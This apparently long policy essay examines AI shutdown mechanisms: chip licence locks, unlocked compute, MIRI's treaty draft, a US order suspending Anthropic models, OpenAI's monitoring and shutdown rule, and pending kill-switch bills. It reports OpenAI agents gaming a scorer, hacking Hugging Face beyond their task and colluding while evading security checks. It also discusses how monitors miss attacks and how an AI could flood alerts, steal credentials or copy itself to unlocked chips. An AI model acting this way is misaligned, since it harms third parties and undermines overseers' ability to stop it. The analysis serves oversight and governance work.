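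None of these tests measures motives directly. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) has a very small model choose between KEEP and STOP in invented shutdown scenarios, and warns that choosing KEEP doesn't show that the model wants to survive. It also cites work by Potter and colleagues on models that act to preserve another model. If that behaviour proves common, a licensing body should be wary of letting one AI screen licence applications for another, even if the screening AI has never resisted its own shutdown.

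### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents made by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated why in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had been testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to leave one another messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

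Many of the agents could not complete their tasks as instructed. They had found another way to produce the right answers, but believed an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and reject answers obtained that way. They broke into Hugging Face largely to look for information about the scorer.

The investigators examined 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. Of these, 97 sought information about the scorer or access to it, and for about 60 this was the main motive. About 30 mainly sought solutions or records of other agents' work. An AI sorted the motives, and the investigators didn't have time to check its results closely. Even if some of the figures are wrong, it is fairly clear that the agents broke into another company's computers to get a passing score, and that this didn't require a wish to survive.

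Some of the agents gave up their own chances to help the rest. One experiment carried a high risk of ending the run of any agent that tried it, but could show the others how the scorer worked. An agent with a lot of its budget left hesitated to risk it, then went ahead after others urged it to. This counts against the idea that an AI will always put its own operation first. It shouldn't reassure key holders, though, because a group of agents willing to sacrifice members for a common project could make many risky attempts to break a lock.

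The agents were also wrong about the scorer. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI was not using a scorer that read the agents' records, so they could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had. They attacked a company to get round an obstacle that didn't exist. The argument that a misaligned AI would attack the keys early assumes that the AI knows what can stop it. But an AI could attack a licensing office because it had misunderstood what the office controlled, or ignore the office because it had not realised that its own licence was about to expire.

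The break-in began with working login credentials that one agent found exposed on the internet and shared with the others. Any agent could use them, like a password, until Hugging Face cancelled them.

Later, one agent accidentally impersonated another. Some agents then began to use digital signatures, and at least 19 published public keys. The investigators found one agent that considered checking a signature but acted on the message without doing so.

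Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few showed some restraint. One considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but it checked with the group first and dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as social engineering. But ethical doubts rarely stopped the agents from hacking. Only three to six seem to have considered alerting a human, and none did.

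The attack is less informative about whether an AI would wait for years before acting, because the agents worked under tight limits and had little to gain by delay. They often thought about how to get past automatic security checks, but the investigators found very little reasoning about hiding from people. That finding is uncertain because the investigators had too many records to read themselves. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read them, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

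## How much AI would lie beyond the keys' reach?

An AI that found enough unlocked chips would not need to steal a key or deceive anyone who held one. A key controls only the chips and servers that check for its signature. On-chip off-switches still lacked working prototypes when Ansari reviewed them, so the AI chips in use today would start outside the system. Even if the main manufacturers began fitting locks to every new chip, the keys would not cover:

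- AI chips sold before the locks arrived
- new chips from manufacturers that refused to fit locks
- consumer hardware, such as gaming graphics cards, which can run smaller AI models
- copies of a model running on any of these, whether its developer published the weights or somebody stole them

### Chips already sold

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that companies had sold AI chips equal in computing power to about 20 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025. The estimate excludes gaming chips.

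Suppose that every new AI chip had a lock from today and that the world's total computing power doubled every ten months. After 20 months, the total would be four times as large, and unlocked chips would provide 25 per cent of it. After four years, the total would be about 28 times as large, and unlocked chips would provide 3.6 per cent, although there would still be as many of them as there are today.

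The ten-month figure matches an older Epoch AI estimate that covered only Nvidia. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power added worldwide each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that pace, total computing power will grow about as fast, and the unlocked share will fall to 2.6 per cent after four years.

Retirement could make a bigger difference. Epoch AI thinks a typical chip lasts three to six years. Sales have grown so fast that chips less than two years old provide about 84 per cent of the total, assuming 2.5-fold yearly growth. If every chip lasted exactly six years, that 84 per cent would still be running four years from now. The share would fall to about 60 per cent of the total if chips lasted five years, and to zero if they lasted four years or less.

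However, owners may retire working chips because newer ones are cheaper to run. If the newer chips had locks, people who wanted to avoid the rules would have a reason to buy the old ones and keep using them.

The illustration is also too optimistic because it assumes that locks are available today. Aarne and colleagues estimate that development would take 18 months to 4 years. If the stock of unlocked chips grows 2.5-fold a year over that period and none are retired, it would reach between 4 and 39 times its present size before the first locked chip went on sale.

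A falling share of unlocked chips is little reassurance, because there could still be enough of them for a dangerous training run. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues make this point in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, arguing against plans that would monitor only new chips. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that AI much smarter than humans could cause human extinction.

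### Doing more with the same chips

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If training became three times as efficient each year, the unlocked chips could do 81 times as much after four years as they can today.

Published estimates of the yearly gain vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2- to 6-fold, citing a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) bases its estimates on newer models that matched older ones with less training. These estimates range from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold, but they rest on few examples, and the paper calls the method "quite unreliable". MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest overall estimate, about 60-fold, which depends partly on the weights its author chose for each level of capability.

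| Yearly gain in efficiency | Gain after four years | Gain if 84% of the chips are still running |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 16-fold | 13-fold |
| 3-fold | 81-fold | 68-fold |
| 6-fold | 1,296-fold | About 1,100-fold |
| 10-fold | 10,000-fold | 8,400-fold |
| 60-fold | 13 million-fold | 11 million-fold |

The last row is hard to believe, since it implies that two H100s could do the work of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. But the MIRI estimate is still relevant because it measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls, and somebody with a few unlocked chips would probably be copying what others had already done.

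Small clusters may gain much less than the table suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that two innovations could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023, the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of training data. Both help more in larger training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical method that would make a tiny training run twice as efficient and a huge one a thousand times as efficient. Developers' training runs have grown about fourfold a year, so some of the measured progress may have come from that growth. A fixed stock of unlocked chips would not provide that part of the progress.

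Running a finished model is also getting more efficient. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates how fast from the prices of running models whose weights anyone can download, because competition should keep those prices close to cost. After allowing for cheaper hardware, it found that efficiency rose about threefold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). The same unlocked chips could therefore run more copies of a model each year, even if nobody used them to train a new one.

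### Published and stolen weights

Key holders can refuse to approve a model's release, but they can't withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. Ansari notes that nobody can recall or patch such a model, and that people can remove or forge the records of where it came from. Adapting a downloaded model typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computation used to train it.

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put published models six to seven months behind the best private ones in hacking ability. Key holders who blocked the release of a model because it was too good at hacking might therefore gain only about half a year before anyone could download a similar one. They would gain more time if the developers of published models also needed licences to train.

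A large model can run on few chips. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, enough to hold a trillion weights at one byte each. A thief who copied those weights could run the model on any unlocked cluster of that size. Limiting how fast data can leave a data centre would slow the theft. At one megabyte a second, the terabyte of weights would take nearly 12 days to copy, which might give guards time to notice.

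Nobody knows how widely a capable model could spread before shutdown became impossible. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists this as a research question and suggests defining a danger level at which publishing a model would leave the world unable to build an off switch.

### The closing period for imposing locks

Governments could impose locks most easily while few companies make advanced chips. Ansari reports that, as of 2023, TSMC in Taiwan dominated production of the most advanced chips, and only Samsung and Intel also manufactured at that level. Rules that bound these three companies and their largest customers would cover most new AI chips.

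Ansari warns that this period is ending, partly because China is investing heavily in its own chip industry. He doesn't predict when it will end, but he thinks it may last about as long as it takes to develop locks and put them into wide use. Aarne and colleagues estimate that this would take five and a half to eight years, including four for the new chips to spread. Those four years fit the earlier calculation, in which locked chips provide about 97 per cent of computing power four years after they go on sale.

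Experts disagree about how far behind China is in chipmaking. Ansari cites one who calls it generations behind in key areas and another who says some of its chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs. The amount of computing power is easier to compare. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, about 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, against 72 per cent in the United States. A large data centre that Huawei built with its own chips has only 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest.

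Even 10 per cent of AI computing power would be a lot to leave beyond the keys' reach. A tenth of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would be 2 million. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million at that time.

The locks themselves could shorten the period. Ansari cites a model of export controls in which overly strict rules push the rival country to develop its own technology faster. If foreign officials could switch off a chip, many countries would have a similar reason to buy from a manufacturer that didn't fit locks.

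### How MIRI's agreement would deal with existing chips

Scher and colleagues published a full draft agreement in November 2025 that would take effect without waiting for locks. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what it took to train DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art in August 2025. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, inspectors from both countries would have to be at the site and approve the work in writing, a role that key holders would perform remotely with signatures.

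Every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility open to inspection. Large data centres could stay where they are, while owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips and use them remotely. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to an approved facility. They would count broken chips as working until they had certified that the chips were destroyed, so owners could not avoid inspection by claiming to have retired them.

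Scher and colleagues rely on physical inspection because today's chips have weak security and their owners could decline a firmware update that added monitoring. They estimate that secure on-chip controls would take two to five years to develop. Retrofitting existing chips might then take only one or two years if inspectors already knew where the chips were. Finding those chips could therefore eventually bring many of them under the keys' control.

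Large clusters are much easier to find. The table combines the agreement's figures with a rough estimate of power use, based on 700 watts for each H100 and another 700 watts for cooling and other equipment.

| Size in H100s | Approximate power | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations | When inspectors should have found clusters this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 3 hours | Day 1 |
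| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 140 kilowatts | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 1.4 kilowatts | 32 years | Never |

Inspectors could find the largest sites from satellite images and power lines, but they would have to trace smaller ones through sales records, interviews and whistleblowers. The search would be easier because ownership is concentrated. According to Epoch AI, five American companies owned 71 per cent of AI computing power at the end of 2025. Smuggling would complicate the search, and Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

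The draft treaty gives governments 120 days to register and move every cluster above the limit, but the search for clusters of 16 to 100 H100s is expected to take two years, according to an appendix. Some governments would therefore miss the deadline unintentionally, and a government that was hiding chips could claim to have done the same.

The 16-chip limit would not work for long if training kept getting more efficient. Scher and colleagues assume that efficiency triples each year and say the limit would have to shrink by the same factor, to about five H100s after one year and a single H100 after two and a half. Ordinary consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough to worry about, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

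They would therefore also ban research that makes advanced AI training more efficient. They think this ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research. But an idea is much easier to hide than a data centre. They also acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

### When a partial lock would still help

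Locking most chips could still make a large difference if dangerous systems need clusters that are hard to assemble in secret. Suppose training such a system takes 10²⁶ operations. At the speeds in the table, 100 H100s would need 32 years. To finish within a year, a developer would need about 3,200 unlocked H100s, which would cost roughly $100 million at 2025 prices and use about 4.5 megawatts. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a cluster of 10,000 chips but are unsure about one of 1,000, so a cluster of 3,200 might escape notice.

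The developer might not need to keep the chips together. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights on computers spread across continents, using ordinary internet connections. Two hundred sites with 16 H100s each would provide the same 3,200 chips, and each site would stay within MIRI's limit. Linking them for training would break the agreement, but inspectors would have to detect the link. Nobody knows yet whether this method can match the largest data centres.

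The protection would also weaken with time. If training became three times as efficient each year, the run that takes 32 years on 100 H100s today would take less than five months on the same chips in four years. The protection would weaken more slowly if most efficiency gains require large training runs. A partial lock is therefore better at delaying a dangerous model than at preventing one permanently.

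Chip licensing offers less protection against a model that already exists, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. An AI that had copied itself to 16 unlocked H100s could keep working without a licence. But it would work more slowly there than in a large data centre, and could run far fewer copies of itself.

How much that matters depends on what makes the AI dangerous. If it has to outdo defenders, such as engineers who use AI to repair software flaws, it may fall further behind as the defenders get access to bigger licensed clusters. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If the danger is that the AI can help someone make a biological weapon, a few unlocked chips could be enough, and a better AI elsewhere may not be able to stop it.

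## Who can order a shutdown now, and who should hold the keys?

Governments and companies can already stop many AI systems by giving orders to the people who run them. In June 2026, the US government used a letter to take two of the most capable models out of service within hours. Nobody yet holds a signing key that can stop the world's AI chips.

### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse, and anyone could use it. Mythos had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners to use in defending computer systems.

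Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the department gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

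The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get round Fable's safeguards and make it find software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, as saying this enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks also said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused.

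Anthropic answered in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws were minor and already known. It later tested several weaker models, including its own small model Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could produce the same exploit code. If that is right, withdrawing Fable did little to keep the technique from attackers. But Anthropic ran those tests itself, and the government did not publish the order or its reasons, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) pointed out that month.

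Senior people at Anthropic then negotiated with the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. US officials told them that the restrictions would end once the company dealt with the security concerns, according to Fortune (2026). On 26 June, the government let some American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after the letter. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests.

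The department probably relied on a power to tell a company by private letter that it needs an export licence, with immediate effect and no public consultation. It had often used such letters to block sales of chip technology to China. Rozenshtein, a law professor, says this was the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. He thinks the legal basis is plausible but doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an export. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

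### What a letter can and cannot stop

The letter worked because Anthropic could cut off access and chose to obey. It would have had no effect on a misaligned AI running on stolen chips.

As Anthropic describes it, the order also restricted people's access to the models rather than the computers running them. American employees could lawfully have kept both models running inside the company. Restricting access may have been sensible if the danger was foreign hackers, but if the model itself was the danger, shutting out customers would have left it running on the company's own servers.

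A chip licence has nearly the opposite strengths. It would have expired and stopped the chips whether or not Anthropic agreed. But a lock that only counts operations can't distinguish Fable from the company's older models, so it would have shut down both, leaving customers without the older models to fall back on.

The case is a weak test of how much harm a sudden shutdown does, because the models had been on sale for only three days. A model that hospitals had used for a year would be much harder to withdraw at short notice. Even so, CEPA, a think tank that studies US-European relations, argues that the order hurt cybersecurity defenders, angered Europeans and helped Chinese competitors.

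### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI changed its own shutdown procedure after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how it works:

1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token, which is a word or part of one.
2. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions.
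3. If an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages safety, security and research staff.
4. The staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

OpenAI aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of the system noticing the activity, so an agent might have an hour before anyone stopped it. The monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it monitors. Since August, it has covered every use in which Astra, then OpenAI's most capable upcoming model, has access to tools.

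The rule settles doubtful cases in favour of stopping, which is better than waiting for proof of danger. But unlike a dead man's switch, it still relies on someone to pause the activity, and OpenAI doesn't say that an agent will stop by itself if nobody answers the alert. An agent could therefore gain time by interfering with the alerts or causing a flood of false ones.

OpenAI says the new system would have paged its staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, Axios reports. OpenAI had already studied that attack, so the claim shows less about how well the system would detect an unfamiliar one. The problems in July also went beyond a lack of warning. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments and failed to act on others.

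The company's eventual aim is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". This would save the half hour people take to decide, but the shutdown would be only as reliable as the alarm. Suppose a company runs 100,000 agents a day, one in a million goes badly wrong, and the monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand. There would be about 100 false alarms a day and one real emergency every ten days. The company could tolerate that if each alarm stopped a single agent, but if each one stopped all its models, they would hardly ever run.

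Monitors also miss attacks. Anthropic tested its own monitoring with 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. According to Axios, the monitoring caught only 8 of the attacks in all ten runs and never caught 20 of them. Automatic shutdown would not have helped with those 20, because nothing would have triggered it.

Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a narrower control, an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator halt one request, one agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. It then blocks the credentials the agent needs to do its work. The agent's program may keep running, but it can't log in to anything that checks with MuleSoft's system. This resembles a human-held key, except that it protects the systems around the AI rather than the chips it runs on.

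Outsiders can't easily check whether these company procedures work. Two House Democrats asked OpenAI about the July attack, and The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) reports that the company replied without handing over the logs.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill in the US House of Representatives that would give the government explicit power to order a shutdown. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to companies that offer an AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The system must also have taken more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, at ordinary cloud prices. The Department of Homeland Security could revise these definitions every year.

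Each company would have to be able to stop its model from answering, cut off users and shut the system down. If an incident occurred, the company would have 15 days from learning of it to report it to the department. An incident means any of the following, outside structured testing:

- Something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the AI down.
- The AI does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
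- The AI hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
- The AI pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by getting hold of its own weights.

Once the department determined that an incident had occurred, it could order the company to take proportionate action, up to a complete shutdown. It would first have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model's weights, warn users and confirm that it had obeyed the order, and the department would then check that it had.

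The last kind of incident is very broad. Read literally, it could include a programming assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the fault. In other ways the bill is narrow, because the department could not issue an emergency order based on a worrying safety test alone. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but under the bill's text an incident must already have happened. The Amazon researchers' report on Fable would probably not have qualified, since they found the weakness by testing.

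Even the attack on Hugging Face might not have qualified under the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the attack began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill says that red-teaming, one kind of testing, takes place in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the agents left the test when they escaped. It would be harder to argue that the model met the requirement that the company offer the AI to others. A misaligned AI might be most dangerous before its release, when the bill would not clearly apply to it.

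A company that disobeyed an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day, compared with up to $2 million for other violations. A company that barely met the revenue test would earn about $1.4 million a day from its AI, so the larger fine would soon ruin it. A company earning $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day and could afford the fine for quite a while. The department would also have to hold a hearing before fining a company, although it could ask the Attorney General to go to court.

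The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force. If the department did not answer within five more days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, and the bill doesn't specify whether the court could suspend the order in the meantime. Keeping the order in force makes sense if a dangerous AI is running, but after a false alarm it could leave a harmless one switched off for at least a week.

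The bill doesn't specify who inside the company should be able to trigger the shutdown, or how many people must agree. It doesn't mention a password, signing key or chip. A company could comply by giving one engineer an administrator's login, which an AI with access to the same network might steal or delete.

By late November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the new members take their seats in January, after which he would have to reintroduce it. The Democrats won majorities in both houses in November's elections. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports interest from both parties in mandatory kill switches, but the law firm adds that divided government makes the scope and timing of any new law uncertain.

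### Other powers and proposals

The European Union already has a power that Lieu's bill would create in the United States. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model in the EU. The Next Web reports that outsiders don't know whether the Commission has done so, because the EU's AI Office publishes nothing about it. The power covers models on the European market, so it may not apply to one that a company uses only internally.

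Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, and companies would need its permission to develop or release advanced models. The Tom's Guide article *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* says the department could also order companies to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, change it or disable it. Work on advanced models would stop until the department had enough staff and had written its safety rules. The House version would generally cover models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, ten times the limit in MIRI's draft agreement.

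Both versions are in committee, and President Trump is unlikely to support them. His Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before a model's release, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. But Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the order to Anthropic created a licensing regime in practice, because companies now have to worry that the government will withdraw any model it hasn't approved.

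The British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch, as Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. The title quotes one objection, that a country with such a switch would still be exposed to AI built in the United States. A British signing key would have the same limit unless chips in other countries also needed Britain's signature.

| Power or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who can order a stop | How the stop happens |
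|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Used in June | Commerce Department | The company cuts off users |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | In force since August | European Commission | The company withdraws the model |
| OpenAI's 30-minute rule | In use | Staff who answer the alert | Staff pause the activity |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | Secretary of Homeland Security | The company uses the shutdown system it must maintain |
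| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | In committee in both houses | A new federal department | The department refuses permission or issues an order |

In every row of the table, a company or its staff must carry out the stop. Neither the AI Kill Switch Act nor OpenAI's published procedure specifies who should hold a credential. The permission in the Sanders and Casar bill, as reported, is a legal one, and no chip would check for it. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) call it "dangerously unclear" who would trigger a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified.

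### Choosing the holders

The choice of holder affects how quickly an AI would stop and who could abuse the power to stop it. The table gives rough judgements for five candidates:

| Holder | Who might capture it | Likely mistakes | Speed | Power over rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its investors, or its own AI | Dismissing real alarms | Minutes | Over its own customers |
| Chipmaker | Its biggest customers, or a government that controls its sales | Approving chips without knowing their use | Hours | Over every buyer of its chips |
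| Regulator | The government of the day | Acting on weak or disputed evidence | Hours to stop, perhaps weeks to restart | Over companies at home and their users abroad |
| Several governments | A bloc that can outvote the others | Failing to agree | Days | Over states outside the bloc |
| Independent custodians | Whoever appoints, pays or threatens them | Trusting bad advice | Hours or days | Little, if they act only on others' orders |

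**The developer** knows its models best and can stop them fastest. It may even do so at its own expense. After the July attack, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. But a developer loses money whenever it stops, and it may be under particular pressure to keep going when a shutdown is most needed. Anthropic, then valued by investors at more than $900 billion, had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public only weeks before the June order.

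A key held by the developer would also be the one closest to the AI. OpenAI expects AI models to "soon drive most security work, including defending against other models". If OpenAI kept a signing key on its own network, the systems protecting that key might include models much like the one it was meant to stop.

**A chipmaker** could reach far more machines, but it knows little about what its customers run on them. As Petrie noted, it also has commercial reasons not to refuse a customer. A key that reached most of the world's AI chips would attract both spies and politicians. In November 2026, Nvidia's chief executive resigned after revelations about his relationship with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that he returned 11 days later, after President Trump lobbied the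 board directly. Nobody has suggested that this involved a key, because Nvidia doesn't hold one, but it shows how many people already want influence over the company.

**A regulator** is the obvious choice if the decision needs public authority, but the June order shows the risk of the government acting without a published standard. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. The Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, whose department was already fighting Anthropic in court, publicly celebrated the order. The government may still have had a good reason, but nobody could tell whether the decision was about security or politics.

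Anthropic says governments should be able to block unsafe models under a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Rozenshtein also thinks Congress should write proper standards. So the dispute is more about what should limit a regulator's power to block models than about whether a regulator should have it.

A continue key would make abuse harder to challenge. The government had to send a letter to stop Anthropic in June, and the company told the public about it within hours. A regulator with a continue key could stop the chips just by letting their licences run out, and the company might have no order to appeal. A licensing law should therefore make the regulator give written reasons for every refusal, and treat a failure to answer as a decision that a court can review.

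**Several governments** sharing the key could prevent one country from using it against its rivals. The June order cut off every foreign user of two American models without consulting any other country. If American officials alone also signed the licences for chips abroad, they could also cut off another country's data centres, including ones running that country's own models. But a decision that took the Commerce Department an afternoon might take a group of governments days, and any government whose signature was essential could threaten to withhold it.

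**Independent custodians**, such as the outside officers who help guard the internet's root key, have no models to sell or rivals to punish, but they may not understand the evidence. This hardly matters in the root-zone ceremonies, where the officers only check that staff have followed a procedure. Custodians of an AI key could have a similarly limited job. They would sign only after receiving a written decision from a regulator and a report from a safety evaluator, and confirming both through a separate channel. They would be of little use if the regulator and the evaluator were both wrong.

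The regulator would then have the legal power to decide but would not hold the key needed to carry out the decision. An official who wanted to misuse the key would also have to deceive or corrupt the custodians, and a thief who broke into the regulator's offices would not find it there.

### Stopping quickly without stopping too much

Different people can decide whether to stop an AI and whether to restart it. Suppose the developer, the regulator and an independent evaluator could each order a pause of up to 72 hours, but extending it took two of the three. The Commerce Department could still have stopped Fable on Friday 12 June, but it would have had until 5:21 p.m. the following Monday to convince Anthropic or the evaluator that the danger was real, or let the model return.

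That would have suited a dispute over safeguards. It is a poor rule for an AI that may be misaligned, because the AI would start running again if the other holders were slow or it deceived them. In such cases, the pause could last until two of the three holders agreed to end it. A single holder could then stop an AI for a long time by claiming to suspect misalignment, so the law would have to specify what evidence is enough. Anyone who ordered a pause might also have to wait before ordering another for the same reason; otherwise a hostile official could keep renewing the pause every three days.

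The harm a shutdown does to people who rely on AI depends mostly on how much it switches off, whoever holds the key. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) complains that the government has only blunt tools for dealing with security problems in AI. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the department to consider a more gradual approach, in which a company might first slow the model, then disable one of its abilities, and only later shut it down. The department would also have to consider whether services could switch to a backup or an earlier version of the model.

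A fallback model has to be ready before the emergency. A hospital that has never tested its software with an older model won't know whether the two work together. An older model also won't help if the signing key controls the chips and the keyholders refuse to renew the chips' licences. Some chips could have longer licences that cover only essential services, though an attacker would then try to run other work on them.

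People will also be more willing to use small, reversible stops. An official whose only option is to shut down a model with hundreds of millions of users may wait too long for certainty. But slowing a misaligned AI for a few days before stopping it might mainly warn it and give it time to react. A gradual response is best when the problem is a faulty safeguard, but much riskier when the AI itself may be resisting.

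### Is a kill switch itself a weakness?

Nvidia has rejected building kill switches into chips. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether the H20, an AI chip it had designed for the Chinese market, had a back door that would let someone track or disable it remotely. American politicians had been calling for exported chips to report their location, which raised Chinese officials' concerns about such features. Nvidia denied that its chips had any back doors.

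A few days later, David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, wrote that the company's chips do not have kill switches and should not have them. He argued that a built-in switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile states could exploit, and would damage trust in American technology. He cited the failure of Clipper as a warning. He also rejected the comparison with remotely wiping a phone, because the phone's owner chooses to use that feature.

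Nvidia had a commercial reason to say this, because it wanted to keep selling chips in China. Reber's argument still deserves an answer, because any mechanism that lets one person stop a chip might let someone else stop it too. If an enemy could shut down every AI chip in a country during a war, the mechanism could do more damage than many of the accidents it was meant to prevent.

A licence lock partly protects against an enemy shutting down the chips, because it doesn't need to accept an "off" command. The enemy would have to cut off the supply of licences until the chips' allowance ran out, or destroy every copy of the key.

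Three further safeguards are often suggested, and each deals with a different problem:

- **A quorum** makes it harder for one thief or one government to use the key. It doesn't help if the lock has a flaw that lets someone bypass the signature check.
- **An open design** lets outsiders look for such flaws before the factory makes the chip, as Blaze did with a prototype of Clipper. But publishing the design doesn't prove that the factory followed it.
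- **An audit** can compare finished chips with the design. Inspectors would have to destroy some of them to see the circuits, so they could check only a sample.

Inspecting a random sample of chips can be quite effective at detecting widespread tampering. If 1 per cent of the chips contained a hidden switch, inspectors who opened 300 at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, provided they could recognise it. If only one chip in 10,000 had been altered, they would need to open about 30,000 for the same chance. Someone who wanted to sabotage a few particular data centres could easily escape such an audit.

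"Back door" is also a slightly misleading term for a lock that everyone knows about, because buyers can read the published licence rules and decide whether to accept them. That addresses the complaint about secrecy, but buyers may still object to the control. China would have little reason to buy chips that depended on American signatures, however well the manufacturer documented them. It might accept a shared key that also required its own signature, but the United States might refuse to give China a veto over the operation of American data centres.

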